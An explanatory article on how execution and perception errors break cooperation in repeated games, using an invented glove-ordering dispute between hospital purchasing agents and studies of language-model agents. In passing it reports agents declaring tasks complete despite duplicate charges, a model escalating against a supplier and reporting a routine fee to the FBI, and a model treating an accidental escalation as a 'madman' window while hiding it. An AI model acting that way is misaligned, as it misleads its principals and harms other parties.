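# Whether AI agents allow for their own execution errors and for misperception

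## Execution errors, misreadings and what it means to allow for them

People, companies and computer programs sometimes do something other than what they chose to do, and others sometimes misread an action that was carried out as intended. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have found that either kind of error can break up cooperation that both sides wanted. Programs built on language models now send email, charge cards and place orders on their owners' behalf, so it matters in practice whether they allow for their own errors and those of other parties.

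In an invented case, two hospitals, Avon and Harrow, buy surgical gloves from a wholesaler that can supply 400 cases a week. Each hospital leaves the buying to a software agent, and the two agents have agreed to order 200 cases each. One Monday Avon's agent orders 200 cases, but a network fault delivers the order twice, and the wholesaler ships all 400 cases to Avon. Harrow's agent finds no stock, sees two orders in Avon's name on the wholesaler's list, and accuses Avon's agent of taking Harrow's share. Avon's agent checks its log, which shows a single successful order, and answers that it ordered 200 cases as agreed. Harrow's agent takes this for a lie and orders all 400 cases itself the following Monday.

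### Two kinds of error

Avon's order was affected by an execution error, which is an action that comes out differently from the one the agent chose. Game theorists also call this an implementation error or a trembling hand, after the image of a player whose finger slips and presses the wrong button. Harrow's agent correctly saw that two orders had gone through and was wrong only about why.

If instead Avon's order goes through once but the wholesaler's list shows it twice, and Harrow's agent reacts to the list, the mistake is a perception error, because Avon's agent did what it chose to do and another party observed or understood it wrongly. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015), a survey of how engineers use game theory in radio networks, distinguishes between the same two terms.

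The two errors call for different repairs. After an execution error, the sides can agree on what happened once Avon's agent has counted the cases in the storeroom, which leaves only the reason to argue about. After a perception error, they disagree about the facts, and Avon's agent may not know that anything looks wrong. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) models this situation by giving each player a good or bad signal about the other's move. The signal is sometimes wrong, and the other player never sees it.

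Language models have made perception errors too. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business and ordered stock by email. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, checked its inventory once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. The goods arrived later, but the model kept writing to the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. Much stronger models have come out since that test in early 2025, but they still have difficulty running such a business. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 machines, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program, though that result concerns stock control and not the treatment of suppliers.

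Execution errors and perception errors together make up noise. The error rate, written ε (epsilon), is the probability that a single action flips or that someone misreads it. Models of noise differ in which moves can fail. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, flip every move with the same probability, so a player who means to cheat may cooperate by accident. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) assumes that only intended cooperation can fail, for example because a player lacks the resources. The second assumption is probably more realistic for a purchasing agent, since a network fault will rarely turn an attempt to buy the whole stock into a fair order.

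### What an agent is, and where choice and outcome part

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out actions that the text requests. The agent that Backlund and Petersson used is a loop, which is close to the simplest possible design. The software gives the model its instructions and a record of recent events. The model writes its next action as a request to a tool, such as one that sends email or checks the stock. The tool carries out the request, the software adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again. The model's only information about past events comes from that record and any notes it has saved.

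The executed action can differ from the chosen one at several points in this loop. The request may never reach the tool. In one vending machine run, OpenAI's o3-mini kept writing that it would move on to the next day without calling the tool that does so, and it made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. A request that does reach the tool may get lost on the way to the outside service, or arrive there late or twice.

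The record may also misstate what the agent chose. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of a language model play a game in which software flipped one move in ten at random. Before its next move, the model read a history that listed the executed moves, including the flipped ones, after the words "You chose". The model could not look up what it had meant to do from that history alone.

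So we need to define intention without having to settle what a language model wants. An agent's intention can be defined as the action it selected before execution. Mahadew and Shock set up their players, which are learning programs and not language models, in this way. The selected moves are hidden, and the executed moves are noisy evidence about them.

This definition leaves out errors of judgment. In another vending machine run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that it had closed the business, noticed that the routine $2 daily fee was still being charged, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It sent the email it chose to send, but it was wrong to treat an ordinary charge as theft. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimates an error rate for language models of between 0.073 and 0.212 per round, based on how often their play departs from the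 nearest simple rule. Some of those departures may well be choices that no simple rule describes rather than execution errors, and the paper warns that modeling them as random flips is a coarse abstraction.

A retry is harder to classify. When a payment request times out, the agent may send it again, and if the first request went through, the customer pays twice. The agent chose to send both requests but did not mean to charge the customer twice. Other parties see only the payments, so it makes sense to count the payment as the action and the duplicate as an execution error.

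### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The glove agreement has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation. Each side either cooperates (orders its agreed share) or defects (orders everything). If both defect, suppose that the wholesaler splits the stock and raises the price, so that both do worse than under the agreement. In the usual numbers, with Avon's payoff first:

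| | Harrow cooperates | Harrow defects |
|---|---|---|
| Avon cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Avon defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Harrow does, Avon gets more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if Harrow cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Harrow defects. The same holds for Harrow. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because it gives each side an average of 2.5.

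A self-interested player who plays the game only once defects. In a repeated game, each player can respond to the other's last move, so cooperation can leave a player better off. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Harrow's agent followed it exactly. Tit-for-tat responds only to the executed move, so it does not take into account that Avon meant to cooperate. The language models that Tirapongprasert and colleagues observed behaved much like tit-for-tat players when they could not exchange messages. At that experiment's 10% error rate, both moves are executed as chosen in 81 rounds out of 100 (0.9 × 0.9), so nearly one round in five contains an unintended move.

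### Four tests

Allowing for error is more than one ability. Four questions separate the parts:

1. Planning: does the agent choose with an eye to what happens if its action misfires?
2. Reporting: does it notice its own error and report it?
3. Reading others: does it give accident a reasonable probability when it interprets another party's act?
4. Foresight: does it foresee that others may misread its own act?

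Avon's agent could have planned for a misfire by labeling its order with an idempotency key, which lets the wholesaler's system recognize a repeat and ignore it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services, such as billing and email, and injected faults into their requests. When every service accepted keys, the agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, so the result mostly applies to agents told to be careful. Without that instruction, the weaker and faster models produced markedly more duplicates, while the strongest did not.

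When a service did not accept idempotency keys, the strongest models usually checked whether a timed-out request had gone through before sending it again. This was good planning, but it did not always prevent duplicates. The models created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when the lookup could show whether the first request had gone through, but in 56% when that request was still on its way and the lookup found nothing.

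In the same experiment, the agents did much worse at reporting. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent declared the task completed. That figure includes agents that had no warning, because when the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw an ordinary success message, as Avon's agent did. It also includes agents that had seen a timeout, even though the final report had a place for listing operations whose outcome was uncertain. An agent can also notice an error and not report it, which is a different kind of failure.

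For reading others, a "reasonable" probability is one that can be calculated. Let p be the probability, before Harrow's agent looks at the order list, that Avon intends to cooperate. If every move flips with probability ε, then the probability that an observed defection was an accident is

pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

With ε at 10% and p at 95%, this comes to about 68%. With p at 50%, it is only 10%. Mahadew and Shock show that accident is the more likely explanation only when p is greater than 1 − ε. At an error rate of 10%, Harrow's agent would need to be more than 90% sure of Avon beforehand. At 1%, it would need to be more than 99% sure, because rarer errors are less likely to explain a given defection. An agent therefore fails this test if it attributes every defection to accident or never considers accident.

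Foresight concerns what the other side can see. After finding 400 cases in the storeroom, Avon's agent might work out how the order list looks to Harrow and write to Harrow first. But an agent can also use such foresight against the other side. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead rival states through a simulated nuclear crisis. Actions sometimes came out more severe than intended, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. After one such accident, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned that the accident "provides a 'madman' window", since the rival might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

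### Why the tests come apart

Each test draws on different knowledge. To plan, an agent needs to know its own tools, and to report errors, it needs to compare what it chose with what happened. To read others, it needs some idea of how often they err, and to foresee a misreading, it needs to know what they can observe. An agent can have some of this knowledge without the rest. The agents in Li's experiment were good at attaching keys but poor at reporting duplicates. The models in Payne's simulation had information about their own accidents, and some reasoned about how the rival would misread them. None told the rival that an escalation was unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider it, and they interpreted the rival's accidents as deliberate. Silence may have looked like the better move in a contest, so the missing reports do not necessarily mean that the models were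 unable to make them. That does not explain why they misread the rival's accidents, since doing so brought them no obvious advantage.

Judging motives kindly is also different from allowing for error. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models to rate the motives of a physician who reports a colleague's fraudulent billing. Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models saw less intent to harm in the physician than people did. But the physician plainly meant to make the report, so we can infer little from these ratings about whether the same models would consider that an action might be a slip. The kind judgments were also easy to change. In a parallel story about an insurance employee, Gemma named a hostile motive in at most 1% of its free answers, but in 55% to 93% when an added sentence gave the employee a grudge. A dispute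 over missing stock could give someone a grudge just as easily.

An agent can also estimate accidents well and use the knowledge selfishly. Mahadew and Shock matched their accident-aware player with a partner that repeats its move after a good result and switches after a bad one. If its opponent always defects, this partner changes its move every round, so the defector alternately scores 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. The partner averages 0.5. The accident-aware player learned to exploit this, only somewhat later than a player with no concept of accident. At the other extreme, a program that always cooperates is as nice as possible but makes no allowance for error. It would overlook both Avon's duplicated order and a deliberate grab every Monday, receiving a payoff of 0 each time.

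## Game theory: what a mistaken move does to cooperation

Harrow's agent answered the duplicated order by ordering the whole stock a week later. Suppose that Avon's agent also plays tit-for-tat and that nothing else goes wrong. On the Monday of the retaliation, Avon's agent copies Harrow's move from the week before by ordering its agreed share, and it gets no gloves. The following week it copies the retaliation and orders the whole stock.

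| Week | Avon | Harrow | Payoffs (Avon, Harrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

The two agents now take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 a week instead of 3. Only another error can change the pattern. In week 3, Avon's agent means to defect and Harrow's means to cooperate. If Avon's order comes out as cooperation by mistake, both have cooperated and will go on cooperating. If Harrow's order comes out as defection instead, both have defected and will go on defecting. *Include noise*, from the documentation of Axelrod-Python, a software library for such games, gives an example of the second outcome. A flipped move in the fourth round starts the alternation, and another in the eighth leaves both players defecting.

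### The long-run average

We can find how often each outcome occurs over many weeks by treating the game as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. The chain has four states, one for each pair of executed moves. In the table below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with Avon's move first, and the error rate is 10%.

| This week | Intended next week | CC | CD | DC | DD |
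|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CD | DC | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| DC | CD | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| DD | DD | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Each row gives the probabilities for next week's outcome. Neither order misfires, and the intended pair of moves occurs, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each order misfires alone with probability 0.09, and both misfire with probability 0.01.

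Each of the four outcome columns also adds up to 1. So if all four outcomes are equally likely this week, the probability of CC next week is ¼ × (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) = ¼, and the same goes for the other three. The probabilities therefore stay equal from week to week, and since no entry in the table is zero, the chain approaches them from any starting point. Each player's long-run average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) also gives this formula.

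At any error rate between zero and one half, not just 10%, the columns still add up to 1 and the average is still 2.25. A lower error rate only delays the decline. If both players start by cooperating, the probability that a given player cooperates in week n is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. This probability falls to 75%, halfway between 100% and 50%, in about 3 weeks at an error rate of 10%, in 34 weeks at 1%, and in 346 weeks, or more than six years, at 0.1%. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". This finding applies to long relationships, and two agents that trade for only twenty weeks at an error rate of 0.1% lose almost nothing.

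Perception errors are as harmful here as execution errors. If both agents send every order correctly but each misreads the other's order with probability ε, the long-run result is still 2.25, because copying a misread order has the same effect as miscopying a correctly read one.

### Forgiving some defections

A player can end such a feud by not retaliating against every defection. In generous tit-for-tat, a player always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability g after the other side defects. A higher g ends feuds sooner but makes defection more attractive to the other side.

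The payoffs limit how often a player can forgive without rewarding defection. Suppose there are no errors, and Harrow defects once against a generous Avon, who forgives with probability g, then goes back to cooperating. Harrow gets 5 in the first week. In the second week it gets 3 if Avon forgives and 0 if Avon retaliates, or 3g on average. Two weeks of cooperation would have brought 6, so Harrow gains nothing by defecting once if 5 + 3g ≤ 6, or g ≤ ⅓. If Harrow defects every week, it gets 5 when Avon forgives and 1 when Avon does not, or 1 + 4g on average. This is no more than the 3 it would get each week from cooperating if g ≤ ½. The single defection sets the stricter limit, so a player can forgive at most one defection in three without making defection profitable.

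With g at ⅓ and the error rate at 10%, we can work out how often two generous players cooperate. After the other side cooperates, a player cooperates with probability 0.9. After a defection, it cooperates with probability ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.367. If c is the long-run probability of cooperation, then

c = 0.9c + 0.367(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.786. Each player reacts only to the other's previous move, so different errors lie behind the two moves of any given week, and the moves are statistically independent. Both players cooperate in 61.7% of weeks, exactly one defects in 33.7%, and both defect in 4.6%. A week with one defector pays the two players 2.5 on average, so the overall average is 0.617 × 3 + 0.337 × 2.5 + 0.046 × 1 = 2.74.

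At an error rate of 10%, two players who always intend to cooperate each defect by accident in one week out of ten. They average 0.81 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89, compared with 3 if they made no errors, and this is the highest average any pair can reach at that error rate. Generous tit-for-tat closes about three quarters of the gap between tit-for-tat's average and this maximum.

Generous strategies do poorly when most other players defect. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* describes evolutionary work from the early 1990s by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which generous players could not get established until harsher players had displaced the defectors. The harsher players then died out themselves. Boerlijst and colleagues likewise write that generous tit-for-tat does very poorly in a population of defectors, whereas strict tit-for-tat can invade one.

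### Win-stay, lose-shift

Another simple strategy repairs mistakes without random forgiveness. It is called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, and the partner of Mahadew and Shock's accident-aware player used it. The strategy repeats its last move after a win and switches after a loss. In the glove game, payoffs of 5 and 3 count as wins and payoffs of 1 and 0 as losses, so it cooperates whenever both sides made the same move in the previous round.

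Avon defects by accident and gets 5 points, so Avon defects again. Harrow gets 0 and switches to defection. In the second week both defect and get 1 point each, so both switch back to cooperation in the third.

Both players intend to cooperate after a week in which their moves matched, and both intend to defect after a week in which they differed. Either way, next week's moves will differ only if exactly one of the two orders misfires. At an error rate of 10%, the probability of that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so their moves match in 82% of weeks in the long run. Both cooperate in 0.82 × 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.01 = 66.6% of weeks, both defect in 15.4%, and their moves differ in the other 18%, for a long-run average of 0.666 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.154 × 1 = 2.60. The pair reaches mutual cooperation more often than two generous players do, but it earns less because both players defect for a week each time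 before they return to cooperation.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, simulated the evolution of large mixed populations of strategies and were surprised by how well win-stay, lose-shift did. They credit its ability to correct occasional mistakes and to exploit unconditional cooperators. A win-stay, lose-shift player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gets a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, which would make it easier for defectors to invade.

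The success of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoffs, though. Boerlijst and colleagues show that in long games, the strategy resists invaders only if defecting once against a cooperator and then going through one round of mutual defection yields less than two rounds of cooperation. In the glove game, the defector gets 5 + 1 = 6, and two rounds of cooperation also yield 6, so the strategy is exactly at the threshold. Errors give the defector the advantage. At an error rate of 10%, a player who always intends to defect averages 2.85 against win-stay, lose-shift, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn only 2.60 from each other.

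### Contrition

Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift treat both sides' mistakes alike. Contrite tit-for-tat tracks which player is at fault by giving each a good or bad standing. A player that cooperates is in good standing. A player that defects is in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and the other player was in bad standing, which makes the defection a fair punishment. A contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

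If Avon's order misfires, Avon falls into bad standing. The next week Harrow defects, which counts as fair, and Avon accepts the punishment by cooperating. Both are then in good standing and go back to cooperating. Each side gets 5 points over the two weeks, which compensates Harrow, and the pair earns 10 of a possible 12 points. Two win-stay, lose-shift players would have earned only 7.

With a 10% error rate, two contrite players average 2.81 per round. When their standings are equal, both intend to cooperate and they average 2.89, with an 18% chance that exactly one of them makes an error and the standings become unequal. When the standings are unequal, one player punishes while the other atones, and they average 2.41. The atonement succeeds 90% of the time, making the standings equal again. The standings are therefore unequal in one round out of six, and ⅚ × 2.89 + ⅙ × 2.41 = 2.81. Contrition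 does better than generosity here because it never punishes the same error twice.

All of this requires a player to know that it erred. Avon's agent did not know, because its log showed a single successful order. A contrite agent with that log would consider itself in good standing, mistake Harrow's punishment for an unprovoked attack, and retaliate. The agents in Li's experiment that were not warned about their duplicates would have had the same problem.

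Contrition also fails when the error is one of perception. Boerlijst and colleagues trace what happens if both players cooperate but Avon misreads Harrow's move as a defection:

1. Avon defects the next week and regards this as fair punishment. Harrow, who has done nothing wrong, cooperates.
2. Harrow now sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it. Avon believes that the matter is settled and cooperates.
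3. Avon sees what looks like a fresh defection and punishes again.

Each player follows the rule but has good reason to think the other broke it. Their average score drops to 2.5, as in the feud between two tit-for-tat players.

Win-stay, lose-shift does repair misreadings. After a misreading, the players' moves soon fail to match, so both defect and then both return to cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues also built a more cautious version, prudent Pavlov, in which a player resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It handles both kinds of error and, unlike win-stay, lose-shift, is stable at the payoffs of the glove game. However, the pair loses many points during a repair, earning 9 of a possible 18 over three weeks after one accident.

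Contrition does very well when execution errors are the only errors. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 evolutionary simulations that started from a population of unconditional defectors, with an error rate of 0.1% and a reward for defection of 5.5 instead of 5. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it took over in 79 of them. But the simulation tracked every player's standing without error, and two hospitals that disagree about last week's order have no such record to settle the dispute.

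### The price of generosity

The table shows, for each of the five strategies, what two players using it earn from each other and what a constant defector (a player who always intends to defect) earns against it.

| Strategy | Average with each other, ε = 10% | Average with each other, ε = 1% | Constant defector's average against it, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.60 |
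| Generous tit-for-tat (g = ⅓) | 2.74 | 2.97 | 2.54 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.60 | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.81 | 2.98 | 1.64 |
| Always intends to cooperate | 2.89 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

These averages also provide a scale for judging strategies written by language models, because *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the same payoffs and 10% error rate for such strategies.

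A constant defector gets less from a generous player (2.54) than another generous player would (2.74), but a subtler opponent can exploit generosity by passing off deliberate defections as accidents. Suppose Harrow intends to defect whenever its last move came out as cooperation, and to cooperate whenever it came out as defection. At an error rate of 10%, Harrow averages 2.82 against a generous Avon, more than it could get by playing generous tit-for-tat itself. Avon's average falls to 2.16, which is worse than in the endless feuds of tit-for-tat. Avon forgives one defection in three to allow for honest mistakes, but it forgives deliberate defections at the same rate, so Harrow profits. A long enough record might reveal what Harrow is doing, but generous tit-for-tat responds only to the last move.

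The supposedly safe limit of forgiving one defection in three came from a calculation that assumed no errors. Errors weaken the deterrent because they reduce how much Harrow's choice affects the way Avon treats it. Some punishments come out as cooperation by mistake, and some of Harrow's honest orders go wrong and draw punishment.

We can redo the calculation with errors. Against a partner who means to cooperate, a defection gains 2 − ε on average. It lowers the probability that the partner cooperates the following week by (1 − g)(1 − 2ε), and each lost week of the partner's cooperation costs 3 + ε. So defection does not pay as long as

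g ≤ 1 − (2 − ε) / ((1 − 2ε)(3 + ε)).

The limit is still close to one third at an error rate of 1%, but it falls to 23% at an error rate of 10% and to 6% at 20%. Above an error rate of roughly 22%, even strict tit-for-tat cannot deter defection in this game. As errors become more frequent, players therefore need to forgive more but can safely forgive less. At an error rate of 10%, two players who keep to the 23% limit average 2.67 instead of 2.74, so each loses 0.07 a week by guarding against the subtle cheat.

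This agrees with Molander's finding that some generosity is possible without a risk of exploitation if the error rate is not too high. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, compared several strategies and also found that the most forgiving ones generally did best under noise but were easier to exploit. Raising the incentive to cooperate made stability easier to achieve. For the hospitals, this incentive could be a wholesaler's discount for weeks when both keep to the agreement.

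Boerlijst and colleagues prove that a player can choose its probabilities of cooperation so that every opponent gets the same long-run average payoff. In the glove game without errors, one such strategy is to cooperate whenever the opponent has just cooperated, one third of the time after only the opponent has defected, and two thirds of the time after both have. Every opponent then averages exactly 3, so none gains or loses by defecting. Against a constant defector, however, the player itself averages only 0.5.

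The best repair therefore depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift under execution errors, using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust, which fits its poor results against the constant defector in the table.

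The difference between adapted and unadapted players makes sense because contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes. If Harrow's order misfires and Harrow plays plain tit-for-tat, a contrite Avon punishes it, Harrow retaliates, and a feud begins. A generous Avon can end the feud on its own. The University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *Coping With Noise* (1996), the web page for Axelrod's chapter about noise, includes a tournament program that uses the rules from his second tournament, whose entrants wrote them for a game without errors. Agents that meet strangers may well face players that are also unadapted to errors.

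### Planning for mistakes as a formal requirement

The strategies described so far respond to errors after they happen, but game theory also has a way to require that players plan for them. The usual test of a set of strategies is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This test ignores anything that never happens in equilibrium, so a set of strategies can pass even if a single mistaken move would be disastrous.

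The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1974), a working paper that a journal published a year later. In his account, players may choose any unintended strategy through a "trembling hand", though only with a small probability, as Luo, Qian and Sun summarize it in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such trembles, as the probability of a tremble shrinks to zero.

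For example, suppose a contract gives Harrow good reason to order only its share, and Avon can reserve its 200 cases in advance for free. If Harrow never makes a mistake, Avon's payoff is 3 with or without the reservation, and both choices are part of a Nash equilibrium. If there is any chance that Harrow will order 400 cases by mistake, reserving is strictly better, because Avon gets 1 instead of 0 when the mistake happens. Only the equilibrium with the reservation is trembling-hand perfect.

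But this requirement is weaker than it looks, because Selten's test takes the error rate toward zero and so never requires a precaution that costs anything. Suppose that the reservation costs 0.05. At an error rate of 10%, its expected gain is 0.1 and it is worth buying, but at 1% the expected gain is 0.01 and it is not. An agent applying the test would attach idempotency keys if they were free, but it would need an estimate of the actual error rate to decide on anything more expensive.

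Theorists also disagree about whose mistakes a player should consider. In a variant called quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player allows for the mistakes of others but not for its own future mistakes. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, quote Jean-François Mertens, who considered this variant far superior to Selten's original. They find some of its consequences odd, because a player may put off a choice and risk a mistake later even when it could secure its preferred outcome now. An agent that can place an order today or tomorrow with the same result should place it today, unless it is certain that it will not make a mistake tomorrow.

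In repeated games, mistakes can even make a strategy more stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once the whole population uses it. Without mistakes, no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If everybody cooperates, for example, nobody has to respond to a defection, so players who would respond differently earn the same and can become more common by chance. With mistakes, every situation eventually arises, and a bad response lowers a player's payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that a strategy can then be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

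Tit-for-tat fails this condition. After Avon's accident, Harrow's agent does better to forgive than to retaliate, because retaliating against another tit-for-tat player earns it alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, while forgiving earns it 3 every week. A modified version of tit-for-tat meets the condition, as contrite tit-for-tat illustrates. Harrow gains from punishing Avon because Avon will not retaliate, and Avon gains from accepting the punishment because doing so ends the dispute.

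Unconditional defection meets Boyd's condition too. If everyone else always defects, a player can only lose by cooperating, whatever mistakes occur. So the theory does not imply that players who allow for mistakes will end up cooperating. In simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues, populations of unconditional defectors did not last, because newcomers arrived in small groups and earned part of their payoff from each other.

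## Game theory: acting on signals that may be wrong

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fixed share of defections, regardless of the other player's record. An agent can also treat each move as evidence about what the other player intends. Bayes' rule, which gave the earlier formula for the probability of an accident, determines how much each move should change the agent's estimate of that intent.

With Avon 95% likely to be friendly and an error rate of 10%, that formula put the probability of an accident at about 68% and the probability of hostility at 32%. A second defection makes hostility the more likely explanation. Among 1,000 partners like Avon, 50 would be hostile and always intend to defect, and the other 950 would always intend to cooperate. In the first week, 45 of the hostile partners would defect, and 95 of the friendly ones would defect by accident. In the second week, 40.5 of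 those 45 and 9.5 of those 95 would defect again on average. A partner that has defected twice in a row is therefore hostile with probability 40.5/50, or 81%. After a third defection, the probability is 97%.

A hostile partner is nine times as likely to defect as a friendly one, so each defection multiplies the odds of hostility by 9. Each cooperative move divides them by 9, so one fair order from Avon in the second week would bring Harrow's estimate of the chance that Avon is hostile back to 5%.

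The table gives the probability that a partner is hostile after one defection and, following the comma, after two in a row.

| Probability of hostility beforehand | ε = 1% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50%, 99% | 8%, 45% | 4%, 14% |
| 5% | 84%, 99.8% | 32%, 81% | 17%, 46% |
| 20% | 96%, over 99.9% | 69%, 95% | 50%, 80% |

A wrong error rate can mislead an agent as badly as a wrong initial estimate. If Avon's orders misfire 10% of the time but Harrow's agent believes the rate is 1%, a single accident will make it 84% sure that Avon is hostile.

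The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent, but software faults often are not. Suppose a fault that duplicates one order has an even chance of duplicating the next. Then 47.5 of the 95 friendly partners defect again in the second week, and the probability of hostility after two defections is 46% instead of 81%.

Avon's agent might also have ordered 400 cases on purpose because it misunderstood the agreement. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, point out that Bayesian models of how people infer each other's goals had generally left out mistakes. Their model allows for confused goals and poor plans as well as execution errors. The difference matters to Harrow because an execution error may never happen again, while an agent with a mistaken plan will order 400 cases every week until someone corrects it.

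### When both sides infer intentions

Two agents that both reason well about accidents can still fail to cooperate. Mahadew and Shock also paired their players that allow for accidents with each other. These players apply Bayes' rule to every move, learn how the partner tends to respond, and plan several rounds ahead. They cooperated well at an error rate of 5%, but between 10% and 15%, mutual cooperation fell to a quarter of all rounds.

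The players could still tell noise from hostility. They planned five rounds ahead and could attribute up to two defections in five rounds to accident. At an error rate of 15%, a partner that meant to cooperate throughout would stay within that limit 97% of the time, and a hostile partner only 3% of the time. But accidents had led to some retaliation, and each player correctly recognized the other's retaliation as intended. Both came to expect less cooperation and offered less. After 500 rounds at this error rate, the players estimated a 26% chance that a partner would mean to cooperate five rounds in a row, compared with 79% at an error rate of 5%.

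There was no such collapse against tit-for-tat, which never changes its rule. Slower learning also helped. In trial runs at an error rate of 10%, players that revised their model of the partner every 50 rounds averaged 2.76 points, close to the 2.81 that two contrite players get. Players that revised it every 5 rounds averaged 1.93, less than two tit-for-tat players get. Mahadew and Shock gave their players the true error rate, so agents that have to estimate it may well do worse.

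### Punishing a known accident

Even if Harrow's agent is sure that a defection was an accident, it may have a good reason to punish it. Green and Porter (1984) show why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, which models firms that collude to keep prices high. Each firm agrees to restrict its output but cannot see how much the others produce. All of them see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed period and then restrict output again.

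In equilibrium, no firm cheats. Every firm can work this out, so it knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could gain by overproducing and the agreement would collapse. Once the war has started, no firm can gain by cutting its output alone.

Suppose the hospitals in the glove agreement no longer see each other's orders and learn only whether the wholesaler ran short. Late deliveries cause a shortage in 10% of weeks when both order their share, and a shortage occurs in 90% of weeks when one hospital orders everything. The payoffs in the earlier table are now averages over weeks with and without a shortage, so a hospital cannot tell from one bad week what the other did. After a shortage, both hospitals order everything for a fixed number of weeks and get 1 each.

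- **No punishment:** A hospital gains 2 points by defecting and loses nothing later, so both defect and get 1 each.
- **One week:** Cooperation lasts ten weeks on average before a shortage, so each hospital averages (10 × 3 + 1) / 11 = 2.82. The punishment costs it 2.82 − 1 = 1.82. Defecting makes punishment 80 percentage points more likely, at an expected cost of 0.8 × 1.82 = 1.45, which is less than the 2 points gained.
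- **Two weeks:** The average falls to (10 × 3 + 2) / 12 = 2.67, and the punishment costs 2 × 1.67 = 3.33. The expected cost of defecting is 0.8 × 3.33 = 2.67, so defecting no longer pays.

Two patient hospitals therefore need to punish every shortage for two weeks, although neither ever causes one. Each loses an average of 0.33 points a week this way, but without the punishment they would lose 2 points a week.

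In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. Normal conduct therefore lasts 40 weeks on average, and the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model the price wars hold the cartel together, although economists had usually read such wars as a sign that a cartel was breaking down.

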